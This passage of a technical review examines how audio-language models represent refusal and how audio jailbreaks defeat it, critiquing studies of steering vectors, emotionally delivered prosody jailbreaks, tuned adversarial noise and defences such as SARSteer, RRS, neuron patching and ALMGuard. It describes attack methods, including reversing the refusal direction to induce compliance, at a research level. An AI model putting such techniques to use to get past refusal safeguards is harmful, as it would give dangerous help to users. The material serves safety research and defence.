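$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

The rows of $X$ are the activations for harmful requests and the rows of $Y$ are those for their harmless partners, after subtracting each group's average. $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score was 0.67 for typed questions and 0.06 for spoken ones. Lin and colleagues take the low spoken score as evidence of a large gap between harmful and harmless speech.

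But CKA subtracts each group's average, which removes the gap between those averages. If every harmless activation equalled its harmful partner plus the same large vector, the two groups would be perfectly separate and CKA would still be 1. The low score for speech must have another cause. Perhaps rewriting a question changes its sound, and therefore its activation, less consistently than it changes the activation for the typed version.

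### Cues other than harmfulness

Even if the clusters are real, something other than harmfulness may separate them. The rewrites use different words and reflect the style of the language model that wrote them. But the typed versions have those differences too, and they overlap in the early-layer plot, so cues found only in speech are a more plausible explanation for an early separation.

Harmful and harmless clips can differ in length. A rewrite that takes half a second longer to say adds about 12 audio vectors in Qwen2-Audio, but perhaps only one or two tokens in text. The synthesiser may also vary its rhythm and intonation with the wording. If someone generates the harmful and harmless clips in separate batches, any difference in voice or settings between the batches will also be a consistent difference between the two groups.

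Roh and colleagues compared synthetic recordings of harmful requests with harmless questions spoken by people. In t-SNE plots, the groups separated most clearly in WavLM, an encoder they use to represent acoustic features, and they attribute this to traces of speech synthesis. In Whisper, whose encoder Qwen2-Audio inherits, the groups overlapped heavily. Lin and colleagues synthesised both of their groups, so traces of synthesis shouldn't separate them, but subtler acoustic cues might. A simple control would be to plot two sets of harmless questions that differ in length or voice. If those separate as clearly in the early layers, the original clusters are weak evidence that the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

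### Two vectors that increased harmful answers

Lin and colleagues used 100 of their question pairs to compute the vectors and the other 250 for testing. The first vector is the average activation for harmless questions minus the average for harmful ones. For the second, they used only harmful questions and subtracted the average for those the model answered from the average for those it refused:

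$$v_1 = \mu_B - \mu_H, \qquad v_2 = \mu_R - \mu_A$$

They took these averages at the last position of the prompt, separately for each layer, and added a tenth of the vector to the activations as the model generated its reply. The table shows the attack success rate on the harmful spoken questions, in per cent.

| Model | No steering | Harmless minus harmful | Refused minus answered |
|---|---|---|---|
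| Qwen2-Audio | 51.6 | 84.0 | 90.8 |
| Kimi-Audio | 15.6 | 72.4 | 30.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 42.0 | 58.8 | 52.3 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 7.2 | 62.8 | 15.2 |
| Voxtral | 34.0 | 50.8 | 26.8 |
| Qwen2-Audio, base version | 62.8 | 45.6 | 46.4 |

The base version is the model before it was trained to follow instructions. In the other five models, the harmless-minus-harmful vector always increased harmful answers, while the refused-minus-answered vector did so in four.

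### Does the sign explain the failures?

The first vector is the usual refusal direction reversed. Cheng and colleagues made text models comply by steering them against the usual direction, so adding the reversed vector should weaken refusal. *AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a steering method for text models, uses a closely related vector to prevent refusals of harmless requests.

The "safe" average comes from safe questions, which the model answers, but the sign is easy to confuse because moving an activation towards "safe" sounds protective. The reversed sign is an inference from the formulas, and Lin and colleagues do not report it as a cause. If it is correct, the vector should reduce refusals in a model whose speech activations *can* be steered.

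Their results allow a rough test of this prediction. For each defence they report the balanced refusal rate, which combines the share of harmful questions refused, $R_H$, with the share of harmless questions refused, $R_B$:

$$\text{balanced refusal rate} = \frac{R_H + (1 - R_B)}{2}$$

A model scores 50% if it refuses everything or refuses nothing. $R_B$ is also reported for three models, so $R_H$ can be calculated from the formula. The next table gives the percentage of harmful questions each of these models refused.

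| Model | No steering | Harmless minus harmful | Refused minus answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 43.6 | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 91.6 | 31.2 | 48.8 |
| Voxtral | 43.2 | 30.8 | 36.0 |

In Qwen2.5-Omni, the reversed vector nearly eliminates refusals. In Qwen3-Omni, refusals fall by 60 points and harmful answers rise by 56, so most of the lost refusals seem to have become harmful answers. Noise would be unlikely to replace refusals with harmful answers almost one for one, although Lin and colleagues describe their vectors as noise. Foo and Lee found the opposite effect with the usual sign, as a speech-derived vector pushed Qwen2.5-Omni towards refusing harmless requests.

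The most direct test would be to subtract the harmless-minus-harmful vector instead of adding it. If refusals rose, the model's responses to speech would be steerable after all. Adding random vectors of the same length would be a useful control.

Two results don't fit the sign explanation. In the base version of Qwen2-Audio, the reversed vector reduced harmful answers. The model's balanced refusal rate stayed near 50% throughout, so it hardly distinguished harmful from harmless questions when refusing, and the drop may reflect less useful replies. The vector also reduced harmful answers in the ordinary Qwen2-Audio on AJailBench, a set of jailbreak recordings, from 48.8% to 38.5%. These two figures may come from different samples, because the first, 48.76% before rounding, isn't a possible score on the 200 recordings that Lin and colleagues say they used.

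#### The second vector

The refused-minus-answered vector points towards refusal, so its sign can't explain why it failed. In Qwen2-Audio it did even more damage than the reversed vector. In Voxtral, harmful answers fell from 34.0% to 26.8%, but refusals fell too, so the vector probably made some replies less useful without making the model refuse.

Too few examples could be the problem in some models. Qwen3-Omni gives harmful answers to about 7% of the questions, so its "answered" average might come from about seven recordings. A shortage of examples doesn't explain the problem in Qwen2-Audio, where the two groups should be similar in size. The groups may also differ in topic. If a model refuses questions about drugs but answers questions about fraud, the vector will partly represent the difference between the two topics.

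Mislabelled replies are another possibility. Lin and colleagues identify refusals by matching phrases and use a language model to judge whether answers are harmful. Without steering, Qwen2-Audio refused 62.0% of the harmful questions by the first method and gave harmful answers to 51.6% by the second. These add up to 113.6%, so at least 13.6% of its replies were counted as both. If Lin and colleagues also used phrase matching to sort the questions for the second vector, some questions were in the wrong group.

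This approach has worked in text models. Zhao and colleagues compute a vector from refused and answered harmful requests in the same way, and their method raised the average share of jailbreaks that Qwen2.5-7B resisted from 41.4% to 91.7%. But they also use a compliance vector and adjust the strength of both vectors for each request, so we can't tell from this comparison whether speech or the fixed strength caused the failure.

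In *AOR-Bench*, Yang and colleagues subtracted a speech-derived vector in Qwen2-Audio, MiMo-Audio and Step-Audio-2-mini, which reduced both mistaken refusals and refusals of harmful requests. They call it a refused-minus-complied vector, but they also describe drawing one group from harmless recordings with background sound and the other from harmful recordings without it. It therefore isn't clear what the vector represents.

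#### Does steering need overlapping clusters?

Lin and colleagues' own plots are evidence against their explanation that steering requires the harmful and harmless groups to overlap. Typed questions separate in the middle layers, where text steering tends to work best, but if overlap were required, steering should fail there. The steering vector is the difference between the two groups' averages, which can be computed whether or not the groups overlap. A wider gap only makes the vector longer. Multiplying a longer vector by a fixed 0.1 pushes the model harder, so speech might need a smaller multiplier.

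The gap between harmful and harmless speech also can't directly explain why the second vector failed, since both of its groups are harmful. A weaker version of their claim is more plausible, namely that a vector computed from recordings may pick up length, voice or topic along with refusal. Their proposed remedy would help with that.

### Steering with a typed refusal

*SARSteer* avoids comparing one recording with another. For each of the 100 harmful spoken questions, Lin and colleagues run the model twice with the same recording. In the second run, they add the typed sentence "I cannot assist with that." to the instruction. They average the activations from each set of runs and subtract:

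$$\hat{v} = \mu_{H+\text{refusal}} - \mu_H$$

Because the recordings are identical, differences in length and voice cancel.

The next step tries to protect harmless requests. Lin and colleagues record activations for 100 harmless spoken questions and use principal component analysis to find the 10 directions along which these vary most. They then remove those directions from the vector. If the columns of $U$ are the 10 directions, the result is

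$$\hat{v}_\perp = \hat{v} - UU^\top \hat{v}$$

For example, if each activation had three numbers and harmless questions varied mainly in the first, a vector of (3, 4, 1) would become (0, 4, 1). Finally, the method adds a tenth of the resulting vector at each layer for every request.

The table compares this with AdaShield and FSD, two typed safety prompts adapted from image models. All figures are percentages on the Figstep questions.

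| Defence | Qwen2-Audio, attack success | Qwen2-Audio, balanced refusal | Kimi-Audio, attack success | Kimi-Audio, balanced refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6 | 70.2 | 15.6 | 61.4 |
| AdaShield | 30.0 | 69.8 | 0.0 | 52.6 |
| FSD | 12.0 | 63.2 | 19.6 | 61.2 |
| SARSteer | 10.8 | 79.95 | 10.0 | 88.8 |

In Qwen2-Audio, FSD is almost as good at preventing harmful answers, but it raises refusals of harmless questions from 21.6% to 63.6%. This is a common problem with safety prompts. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that one such prompt increased refusals of harmless requests from 17.1% to 46.1% across ten open models. SARSteer had little effect on general ability. It changed each model's average score on AirBench, a ten-point test of audio understanding, by 0.1.

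In Kimi-Audio, harmful answers fell by less than 6 points, so much of the 27-point rise in the balanced rate probably came from fewer refusals of harmless questions. This is odd, because a vector that represents refusal shouldn't have that effect. The phrase list may be partly responsible. It counts any reply containing "avoid" or "It's important to note" as a refusal, and a helpful answer to a borderline question could easily contain either. Steering might then improve the score by changing how the model phrases its answers.

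The attack success rates are probably too high, both with and without steering, because the judge tends to mark safe replies as harmful. Human annotators checked 500 replies and agreed with the judge on 90.8% of them. In 43 of the 46 disagreements, the judge had marked a reply as harmful that the humans considered safe, typically one that refused and then discussed the topic.

Results are weaker in newer models. Harmful answers fell from 42.0% to 31.2% in Qwen2.5-Omni, from 7.2% to 5.2% in Qwen3-Omni and from 34.0% to 30.0% in Voxtral. The balanced rate rose by 8 points in Qwen2.5-Omni but fell slightly in the other two.

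#### Why doesn't the vector affect every request equally?

*AlphaSteer*, a method for text models, starts from the problem that adding one refusal vector to every input also causes refusals of harmless ones. Lin and colleagues argue that their projection step solves this. They approximate the refusal score near an activation $h$ as $w \cdot h + b$, where $w$ describes how the score responds to small changes. Steering then changes the score by

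$$\Delta s \approx 0.1\, w \cdot \hat{v}_\perp$$

For harmless requests, they assume that $w$ lies within the 10 removed directions, which makes the change close to zero. But the removed directions describe how harmless requests differ from one another, and that doesn't determine $w$, which depends on the later layers.

They also measured the dot product $\hat{v}_\perp \cdot h$ for individual requests in Qwen2-Audio. It averaged −552 for harmful questions and −651 for harmless ones, a moderate difference. But in their approximation, this quantity doesn't change the effect of steering, because $h$ doesn't appear in $\Delta s$.

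A simpler explanation may be that steering is selective because the model already places harmful and harmless spoken questions at different distances from refusal. Suppose that a model refuses any question that scores above 5, and that harmful spoken questions score 3 and harmless ones −3. Adding 3 to both raises them to 6 and 0, so the model refuses only the harmful ones. If so, Lin and colleagues would be relying on the separation they describe as unusable.

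The projection step still seems to help somewhat, since without it harmful answers were about as rare but the balanced refusal rate was lower. A second comparison is less informative. Lin and colleagues tested an alternative that subtracts the projection of the average harmless activation *onto* $\hat{v}$, and they attribute its poor results to the lack of principal component analysis. But that projection is a multiple of $\hat{v}$, so subtracting it changes only the strength of the steering and possibly its sign.

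The method's success is also weak evidence about how a model recognises harmful speech, because harmful answers still fell to 27.6% in Qwen2-Audio and 6.8% in Kimi-Audio when Lin and colleagues computed the vector from harmless recordings plus the refusal sentence. The vector represents the effect of a typed refusal, and the experiments show that it can make the backbone refuse while processing speech.

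### Training the model to separate the requests

A year earlier, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025) had used the clusters as a training target in *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*. Their method, RRS, pushes the last-layer activations of harmful spoken questions, taken at the final position, towards a region where the model refuses, and keeps those of harmless questions out of it.

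The training set pairs 700 harmful questions with 700 harmless ones, and the questions in each pair differ by only one to three words. For example, a question about how to teach a dog to kill cats is paired with one about how to teach the dog to befriend them. Such close pairs make it harder for the model to learn to refuse based on topic.

To find the direction of the push, they needed activations from refusals, but Qwen-Audio didn't refuse any of the harmful questions. So they added a typed hint telling the model to refuse. They then subtracted the average activation for harmless questions without the hint from the average for harmful questions with it. The result, $\Delta$, gives a change for each number in the activation.

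They then kept only the changes that most increase the score of the refusal opener "I". Each change $\Delta_p$ contributes $w_p \Delta_p$ to that score, where $w_p$ is the corresponding output weight. They ranked the contributions, kept the top 25% or 51% depending on the model, and set the other changes to zero. If $V_0(d)$ is the original model's activation for recording $d$ and $\Delta^s$ the trimmed vector, the targets are

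$$V_{\text{target}}(d) = \begin{cases} V_0(d) + \Delta^s & \text{if } d \text{ is harmful} \\ V_0(d) - \Delta^s & \text{if } d \text{ is harmless} \end{cases}$$

Training minimises the squared distance between the model's activations and these targets, plus a penalty for changing the weights too much. The table gives results, in per cent, for spoken questions with a typed instruction and for over-refusal.

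| Model | Attack success, before | Attack success, after | Over-refusal, before | Over-refusal, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 56.7 | 7.5 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 28.1 | 5.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 10.0 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

RRS raised over-refusal by an average of 0.88 percentage points. When the researchers instead used the same pairs to train the models directly to begin their answers to harmful questions with "I", over-refusal reached 6.2% to 10.1%. RRS lowered Qwen-Audio's score for spoken conversation from 6.03 to 5.43 out of 10, but barely lowered the scores of the other two models. The method targets plain harmful questions, and its developers warn that jailbreaks may still work.

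Before any defence, Qwen2-Audio refused 1.3% of harmless rewrites of Figstep questions in this study and 21.6% in Lin and colleagues' tests. The two sets of rewrites differ, but such a large gap is another reason to suspect the phrase list. Lin and colleagues also tried RRS on Qwen2-Audio and found no benefit, with harmful answers at 52.4%. They trained it on only 100 samples, so their result mainly shows that RRS needs more data than steering does.

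Yang and colleagues' t-SNE plots of Qwen-Audio show harmful and harmless questions starting out mixed and separating into two clusters over ten rounds of training. The training objective pushes the two groups in opposite directions, so the clusters show that training worked but are little evidence of how refusal normally arises. A target chosen for its effect on the token "I" also doesn't show what earlier layers contribute.

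The researchers trained small modules added to the backbone and kept the audio encoder frozen. Before training, Qwen-Audio refused none of the training questions. Afterward, it refused most of the harmful spoken questions in the test and still answered nearly all the harmless ones. Because the encoder had not changed, its output must already have contained enough information to tell the two apart, and changes to the backbone were enough to make the model use that information.

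## What changes inside the model when an audio jailbreak succeeds?

Most of the experiments so far used plain harmful requests read aloud in a calm voice. An audio jailbreak can keep the words and change only the sound. Researchers have studied what happens inside models during two such attacks. One changes how the speaker delivers the request, and the other adds faint, specially tuned noise to the recording.

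Such an attack could make the model fail at any of three steps.

| What goes wrong | Words of the request | Sign of danger | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model mishears the request | Lost | Weak | Weak |
| It understands the words but misses the danger | Intact | Weak | Weak |
| It detects the danger but doesn't refuse | Intact | Strong | Weak |

The refusal signal is weak in all three cases, so a drop in that signal doesn't explain how an attack works. But a model that answers with detailed, relevant instructions must have picked up at least some of the topic.

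### The same words in a different voice

Qian and Li (2026), in *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, used a speech synthesiser to read 100 harmful requests in six styles. They dropped five requests after quality checks and played the other 95 to Qwen2-Audio. A reply counted as harmful if at least two of three automatic judges classified it as harmful and it had more than 50 tokens of substance. The last column shows how far activations extended along a refusal direction measured on a separate set of examples.

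| Style | Harmful answers, out of 95 | Projection on the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4 | +0.42 |
| Whisper | 28 | Not reported |
| Commanding | 29 | −0.24 |
| Fast | 32 | −0.18 |
| Anger | 35 | Not reported |
| Panic | 38 | −0.31 |

The commanding recordings used a different speaker's voice, so only the other five styles can be compared without a change of speaker. Among those five, changing the delivery made harmful answers seven to nearly ten times as common. The effect was smaller in GPT-4o, where at least one of the six recordings succeeded for 15 of the 95 requests (about 16%), compared with about 2% for the neutral voice alone.

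Human speech can also jailbreak a model. Three people were coached to sound panicked and recorded 20 requests each, and 25 of the 60 recordings got harmful answers. The main text doesn't report how often the same people got harmful answers when speaking neutrally.

Emotional wording had much less effect than an emotional voice. Adding urgent or angry phrases to requests read in a flat voice produced 11 harmful answers. Reading the original words with emotion produced 44, and combining the two produced 48. The 44 may overstate the effect of voice, because it equals the number of requests for which any of the six recordings succeeded, so each request may have had several attempts. No single style exceeded the 38 from panic, but that is still far more than the 11 from emotional wording.

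Mishearing is unlikely to explain most of these successes. Qian and Li excluded requests whose recordings a speech recogniser transcribed poorly, and the model must have picked up the topic to give a long harmful answer. They suggest that safety training may have included little emotional speech, or that the model treats distress as a crisis in which it should help. The second explanation fits the higher success rate for self-harm requests (10 of 15) than for hate speech (4 of 14). It fits the fast style less well, since speaking quickly doesn't by itself signal distress.

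#### Does the voice weaken the refusal signal?

Activations pointed toward refusal when the voice was neutral and in the opposite direction for the other three styles. Their similarity to a "refusal centroid", a reference point for refusals in layer 14, also fell from 0.92 to 0.65 with emotional delivery. Arditi and colleagues saw a similar effect in a small text model, where a meaningless string suppressed the refusal direction.

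The size of the drop doesn't closely match the number of harmful answers. The commanding voice moved activations further than fast speech did but produced slightly fewer harmful answers. This comparison is weak evidence either way, because it covers only four styles and the projections come from a different set of examples.

The drop could reflect a shifted baseline for all panicked speech or a smaller difference between harmful and harmless requests. Qian and Li don't report separate projections for harmful and harmless requests in each voice, which we would need to tell these explanations apart.

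#### One attention head

Qian and Li also looked for individual attention heads that might carry the effect. They gave each head a score:

$$I = \text{AUROC} \times |\Delta_{\text{refusal}}|$$

The first factor measures how well a probe on the head's output separates harmful from refusal-related activations. The second is how much the head's similarity to the refusal centroid changes between a neutral and a panicked voice. Head 11 in layer 14 ranked first, with a score of 0.81 × 0.27, or about 0.22.

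Researchers ranked the heads on 60% of a 200-example set and tested the top-ranked head on the rest. Restoring "benign" activations in that head made harmful answers less frequent. Restoring them halfway had an intermediate effect, and a random patch changed little. This graded response is consistent with the head contributing to refusal.

But the main text gives no effect sizes, so the patch might have prevented most of the harmful answers or only a few. It also doesn't make clear whether the benign activations came from the same request in a neutral voice or from a harmless request. If they came from a harmless request, the patch might reduce harmful answers by removing part of the original request.

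Heads that respond to emotion tend to score higher, whether or not they influence refusal. Patching the second-ranked head, or one that responds strongly to panic but has a low probe score, would show whether head 11 is unusual. Qian and Li describe 28 layers of 28 heads, but Qwen2-Audio has 32 layers, so they may have searched only part of the model or described it incorrectly.

They call the analysis exploratory and say that it identifies a candidate but does not establish a unique mechanism. That seems right, since the internal result comes from one head in one model and is much weaker than the behavioural result.

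### Noise tuned to the model

In the second kind of attack, someone with access to a model's weights tunes faint noise until the model begins to agree to the request. Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025) tested this attack in *SPIRIT* on 246 harmful requests spoken in three synthetic voices. It succeeded 79.5% of the time with Qwen2-Audio and 91.7% with LLaMA-Omni. Clean recordings and recordings with random noise never succeeded, so the attack depends on the pattern of the noise.

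Their definition of success is loose because it counts any reply that agrees to the request. One attack counted as a success when Qwen2-Audio, asked for a book promoting illegal drugs, offered a summary of *The Great Gatsby*. Some replies that complied and then refused also counted.

The same definition can miss harmful answers that don't begin agreeably. Djanibekov and colleagues report no successes with clean recordings on LLaMA-Omni, but *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that the model gave harmful answers to 41% of 520 clean requests. Foo and Lee excluded LLaMA-Omni from their study because it refused almost nothing. Qwen2-Audio is a better test case. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, noise raised its rate of harmful answers from 0.8% to 76.7%.

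#### Repairing the activations

Djanibekov and colleagues used patching as a defence. They first measured how much the noise changed each MLP neuron. If $A_i(x_n)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ at position $n$ of a clean recording and $\delta_n$ is the noise, the average change over $L$ positions is

$$\Delta A_i = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{n=1}^{L} \left| A_i(x_n + \delta_n) - A_i(x_n) \right|$$

Three interventions were tested on the few per cent of neurons with the largest changes, in either the encoder or the backbone. The first, patching, replaces a neuron's noisy activation with the one from a cleaner version of the recording. The second adds 1 to the activation, and the third sets it to zero.

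The table shows results for Qwen2-Audio. The defence rate is the percentage of attacked recordings that didn't get an agreeable reply. Usefulness is a score out of 10 for answers to ordinary questions about audio.

| Intervention | Defence rate | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5 | 6.77 |
| Denoise the recording | 99.2 | 6.28 |
| Patch 5% of encoder neurons | 99.3 | 6.49 |
| Zero 1% of encoder neurons | 99.6 | 6.49 |
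| Patch 5% of backbone neurons | 96.3 | 6.80 |
| Patch 20% of backbone neurons | 99.1 | 6.83 |
| Add 1 to 5% of backbone neurons | 68.4 | 6.75 |
| Zero 5% of backbone neurons | 60.2 | 6.63 |

Ordinary denoising stops nearly all the attacks but makes the model less useful. Patching the backbone seems to avoid this loss of usefulness. However, for each kind of patching, Djanibekov and colleagues measured safety by patching in activations from the original clean recording, which a real defender wouldn't have. They measured usefulness with activations from a denoised copy instead.

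They therefore don't show that any one version of the method achieves both 96.3% and 6.80. Patching from denoised audio may well stop most attacks, since denoising alone does, but the defence rate for this patching is missing. The method also takes about three times as much computation as an ordinary reply.

#### Do the patched neurons control refusal?

A large change in a neuron's activation doesn't necessarily affect refusal. Suppose noise changes one neuron's activation by 4 units and another's by 0.5, and each unit lowers the refusal margin by 0.1 for the first neuron and by 6 for the second. The first neuron ranks higher by size of change, but it lowers the margin by only 0.4, while the second lowers it by 3.

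Patching can also restore several things at once. The clean recording contains the same harmful request, which Qwen2-Audio refuses. Its activations may represent the words more clearly, represent the request as harmful, or contain the beginnings of a refusal. When the patched model refuses, we can't tell which of these caused the refusal.

Encoder patching also works, which is a reason to doubt that the neurons are specific to refusal. The noise has to pass through both the encoder and the backbone, so repairing enough of the signal in either one should undo the attack, regardless of which one refusal depends on.

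Zeroing neurons is more informative because it uses nothing from a clean recording. When Djanibekov and colleagues zeroed the most noise-sensitive 5% of backbone neurons, the defence rate rose from 20.5% to 60.2%. If the additional safe replies were refusals, the model could refuse without those neurons, so they would be better described as a route for the attack than as the source of refusal.

Some of those replies may not be refusals, since phrase matching counts a broken or irrelevant reply as safe. The small loss of usefulness suggests that the model could still write sensible answers, at least to ordinary questions. Another result shows the weakness of phrase matching more clearly. Adding 1 to just 0.1% of encoder neurons gave a perfect defence rate, but the model then got 86% of words wrong when transcribing clean speech.

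Djanibekov and colleagues also compared patching the most noise-sensitive neurons with patching random ones. They report that patching the sensitive neurons gave an effective defence with far fewer neurons, though they show the results only as graphs. This supports using their ranking to find where noise has a large effect. It doesn't show that these neurons have a special role in safety, because patching the most changed neurons removes more of the noise than patching the same number at random. A fairer control would patch enough random neurons to remove the same total change.

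#### When does the noise leave the audio positions?

Chen and colleagues patched in the opposite direction, to try to restore an attack. They weakened 12 successful attacks on Qwen2-Audio by removing part of the noise from each. They then copied the activations at the audio positions from each full attack into its weakened run, one layer at a time.

| Where they restored the attack's activations | Share of attacks that returned |
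|---|---|
| Projector output | 83% |
| Layer 8 | 67–75% |
| Layer 12 | 33% |
| Layer 16 | 8% |
| Layers 18 to 30 | 0% |

Chen and colleagues reject the conclusion that these results place the attack at the projector. Copying the activations at an early layer makes them available to all later layers. By layer 18, the positions after the audio may already have drawn information from the weakened recording, so changing the audio positions comes too late.

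This timing agrees with the causal tracing by Chen, Huang and Lee, where restoring the same model's text positions began to matter at around layer 18. Together, the studies suggest that the information the model takes from the recording moves out of the audio positions in the middle of the backbone. They don't show whether the noise has by then changed the words, hidden the danger or suppressed refusal.

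A second result shows that correlations can be misleading here. Chen and colleagues removed part of the noise and measured how much the activations at the audio positions changed. The more they changed, the more likely the attack was to fail, and this correlation was stronger at layer 30 than at the projector. Yet restoring the attack at layer 30 never worked. The activations there reflect how strong the noise was, but the model no longer seems to depend on them for its reply.

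The sample has only 12 recordings, so a result of zero is compatible with a true rate as high as 26%. Patching several layers at once would be a better test, and Chen and colleagues list it as future work.

### Do models have "safety shortcuts"?

In *ALMGuard*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025) tried to counter attacks by adding a sound pattern of their own to every recording. They hypothesised that safety-trained models contain "safety shortcuts", hidden pathways or sensitivities to certain inputs that lead to safe behaviour, and that a suitable pattern would activate them.

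To find the pattern, they took 50 harmful recordings, applied three attacks and adjusted the pattern until the model tended to reply with a fixed refusal. They restricted it to certain frequency bands so that the model could still understand speech. For each band $f$, they calculated

$$s_f = \frac{g_f^{\text{safe}}}{g_f^{\text{speech}} + \varepsilon}$$

The top term measures how strongly a small change in the band affects the refusal, and $g_f^{\text{speech}}$ measures how strongly it affects transcription. The tiny constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. A band with values of 6 and 2 scores about 3, so it ranks above a band with values of 8 and 4, which scores about 2. They used the 48 highest-scoring bands out of 128 in three of the four models tested.

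ALMGuard therefore locates a set of frequencies in the input, not a layer, neuron or attention head that acts as a shortcut. Jin and colleagues found similar bands in all four models and suggest that the models share similar shortcuts. But they used Whisper to calculate the speech term, which would make the rankings more alike even if the models' safety mechanisms differed.

#### How well does ALMGuard work?

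The table shows average attack success rates, in per cent, across Qwen2-Audio, LLaMA-Omni, Lyra-Base and Qwen2.5-Omni. The first three attacks add noise, and the others change or add words. Random noise, one of the simpler defences in the study, is a useful comparison.

| Attack | No defence | Random noise | ALMGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise after the request | 53.5 | 15.0 | 4.6 |
| Noise throughout the recording | 68.5 | 22.4 | 7.8 |
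| Noise before the request | 29.3 | 15.4 | 1.9 |
| Repeatedly reworded request | 39.1 | 35.5 | 26.3 |
| Written examples of compliance | 18.3 | 21.2 | 10.9 |
| Persuasive wording | 41.2 | 42.9 | 36.0 |
| Average | 41.6 | 25.4 | 14.6 |

The paper's abstract gives an average of 4.6% for advanced audio attacks, which matches only the first row. ALMGuard works very well against noise but much less well against changes in wording. This would make sense if ALMGuard mainly disrupts the attacker's noise, which is fragile. Chen and colleagues studied the attack that adds noise throughout the recording. They divided its noise into eight frequency bands of equal energy, and removing any one band cut the success rate from 77% to between 7% and 16%.

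In Qwen2-Audio, ALMGuard may work mostly by disrupting the attack noise. Random noise reduced the success of the first attack from 86.4% to 3.7%, and ALMGuard reduced it to 3.1%. But in LLaMA-Omni, random noise only reduced it from 78.1% to 54.8%, while ALMGuard reduced it to 2.9%. ALMGuard also cut the success of reworded requests in LLaMA-Omni from 40.9% to 12.8%, although those recordings contain no attack noise to disrupt. ALMGuard's pattern must do something else there, probably pushing the model towards refusal, which the pattern was tuned to produce.

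That push doesn't require an existing shortcut. With enough tuning, a sound pattern might make a model say almost anything, and the attacks rely on such tuning too. Evidence for a natural safety pathway would have to come from inside the model. Researchers could check whether the pattern moves activations along the refusal direction, and whether it still works after they remove that direction.

Jin and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that the defence should work on new attacks. Let $\hat{R}$ be the average loss on $n$ training recordings, scaled from 0 to 1, and $R$ the expected loss on real attacks. For a fixed sound pattern, with probability at least $1-\alpha$,

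$$R \le \hat{R} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

With 150 recordings and $\alpha = 0.05$, the last term is 0.11. However, the result assumes that the recordings are a random sample of real attacks and that the pattern was chosen independently of them. Jin and colleagues instead selected three attack methods and tuned their pattern on the same recordings. The poor results for persuasive wording show that the guarantee doesn't extend to every new attack.

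ALMGuard did less well in other tests. Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) retrained it for Qwen2-Audio in *AEGIS* and tried it on three other sets of jailbreaks. The rate of unsafe answers rose from 12.6% to 13.1% on one set, from 42.5% to 43.6% on another and from 16.7% to 22.7% on the third. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 12 percentage points. Many of these jailbreaks rely on meaning, other languages or several speakers, so they are a hard test for a defence against noise.

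ALMGuard reduced attackers' success on LLaMA-Omni by only 11.9% when they tuned their noise with the defence already in place. It did better than the other defences in that test, but an attacker who knows about it can get around it most of the time.

The defence also makes the models worse at ordinary tasks. In Qwen2-Audio, the word error rate rose from 6.9% to 8.7%, and it would have risen to 26.9% without the restriction to certain bands. In Qwen2.5-Omni, 48 bands weren't enough to stop reworded requests, so Jin and colleagues used all 128. The quality of its ordinary answers then fell from 7.26 to 6.02 out of 10.

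Chen and colleagues tested the selected bands differently, by removing about a tenth of the attack noise's energy from either ALMGuard's bands or random ones. The attack succeeded 15% of the time after removal from ALMGuard's bands and 17% on average after removal from random ones, which is too close to show a difference. The result gives no sign that attacks depend especially on ALMGuard's frequencies, though it doesn't test ALMGuard's own sound pattern.

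### Misheard, not recognised as harmful, or not refused?

Some evidence suggests that tuned noise interferes with speech recognition. Djanibekov and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe attacked recordings and found that it got sensitive words wrong most often. In one request, it transcribed "bomb" as "van". Word error rates reached 15.0% for requests about explosives, compared with 0.6% for one level of random noise. Qwen2-Audio's encoder comes from Whisper, so the model could make similar mistakes.

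The published figures for Qwen2-Audio show almost no relationship between a topic's transcription error rate and how often attacks on it succeed. If mishearing were the main cause, attacks should succeed more often on topics with more errors. Drug requests had the highest error rate, 16.7%, but a below-average success rate of 75%. Requests about killing someone had an above-average error rate of 12.1% and the lowest success rate, 64%. This is a rough check because it covers only eight topics, and an overall error rate can miss the loss of one crucial word.

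Some replies to attacked audio also name the dangerous subject that Whisper tends to mistranscribe. Qwen2-Audio may have recognised the word in the speech, or the noise may have caused it to name the subject, since attackers tune the noise towards a particular reply and that reply may include the word.

Noise may also add something that resembles speech. *I am bad* (2025) reports that when researchers optimised jailbreak audio without limiting how noticeable it was, the audio came to encode first-person speech with negative or sinister language. The backbone might then receive the equivalent of extra words, which would make the attack more like a text jailbreak than a failure to recognise speech. This finding comes from one model, and the study also produced less noticeable attacks that may work differently.

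When a jailbreak changes how a request is spoken, the evidence against mishearing is better, but two other explanations remain. A panicked voice might keep the model from representing the request as harmful, or it might weaken the model's response to that harmfulness. The drop along the refusal direction fits both. Liao and colleagues found that probes could still distinguish successful jailbreaks from harmless requests in six models, which favours the weakened response. However, their harmful and harmless recordings came from different sources, so the probes may have detected some other difference between them.

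Researchers can't yet tell the three possible failures apart for either kind of attack, and the two kinds may cause different failures. One experiment could narrow the possibilities. Researchers could take requests that Qwen2-Audio refuses in a clean, neutral recording but answers after an attack, and ask the model to repeat the words of the attacked version. For the requests it repeats correctly, they could restore only the lost component along the refusal direction. If the model refused again, the attack would work at least partly by reducing that component. To learn why the component was reduced, they would still need to measure separately whether the model had recognised the danger.

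## Do the same components explain why text jailbreaks also work as speech?

Many jailbreaks written for text still work when a speech synthesiser reads them aloud. The typed and spoken versions may weaken refusal through the same components, but no published study appears to have tested this by intervening on a model as it processes each version of a jailbreak.

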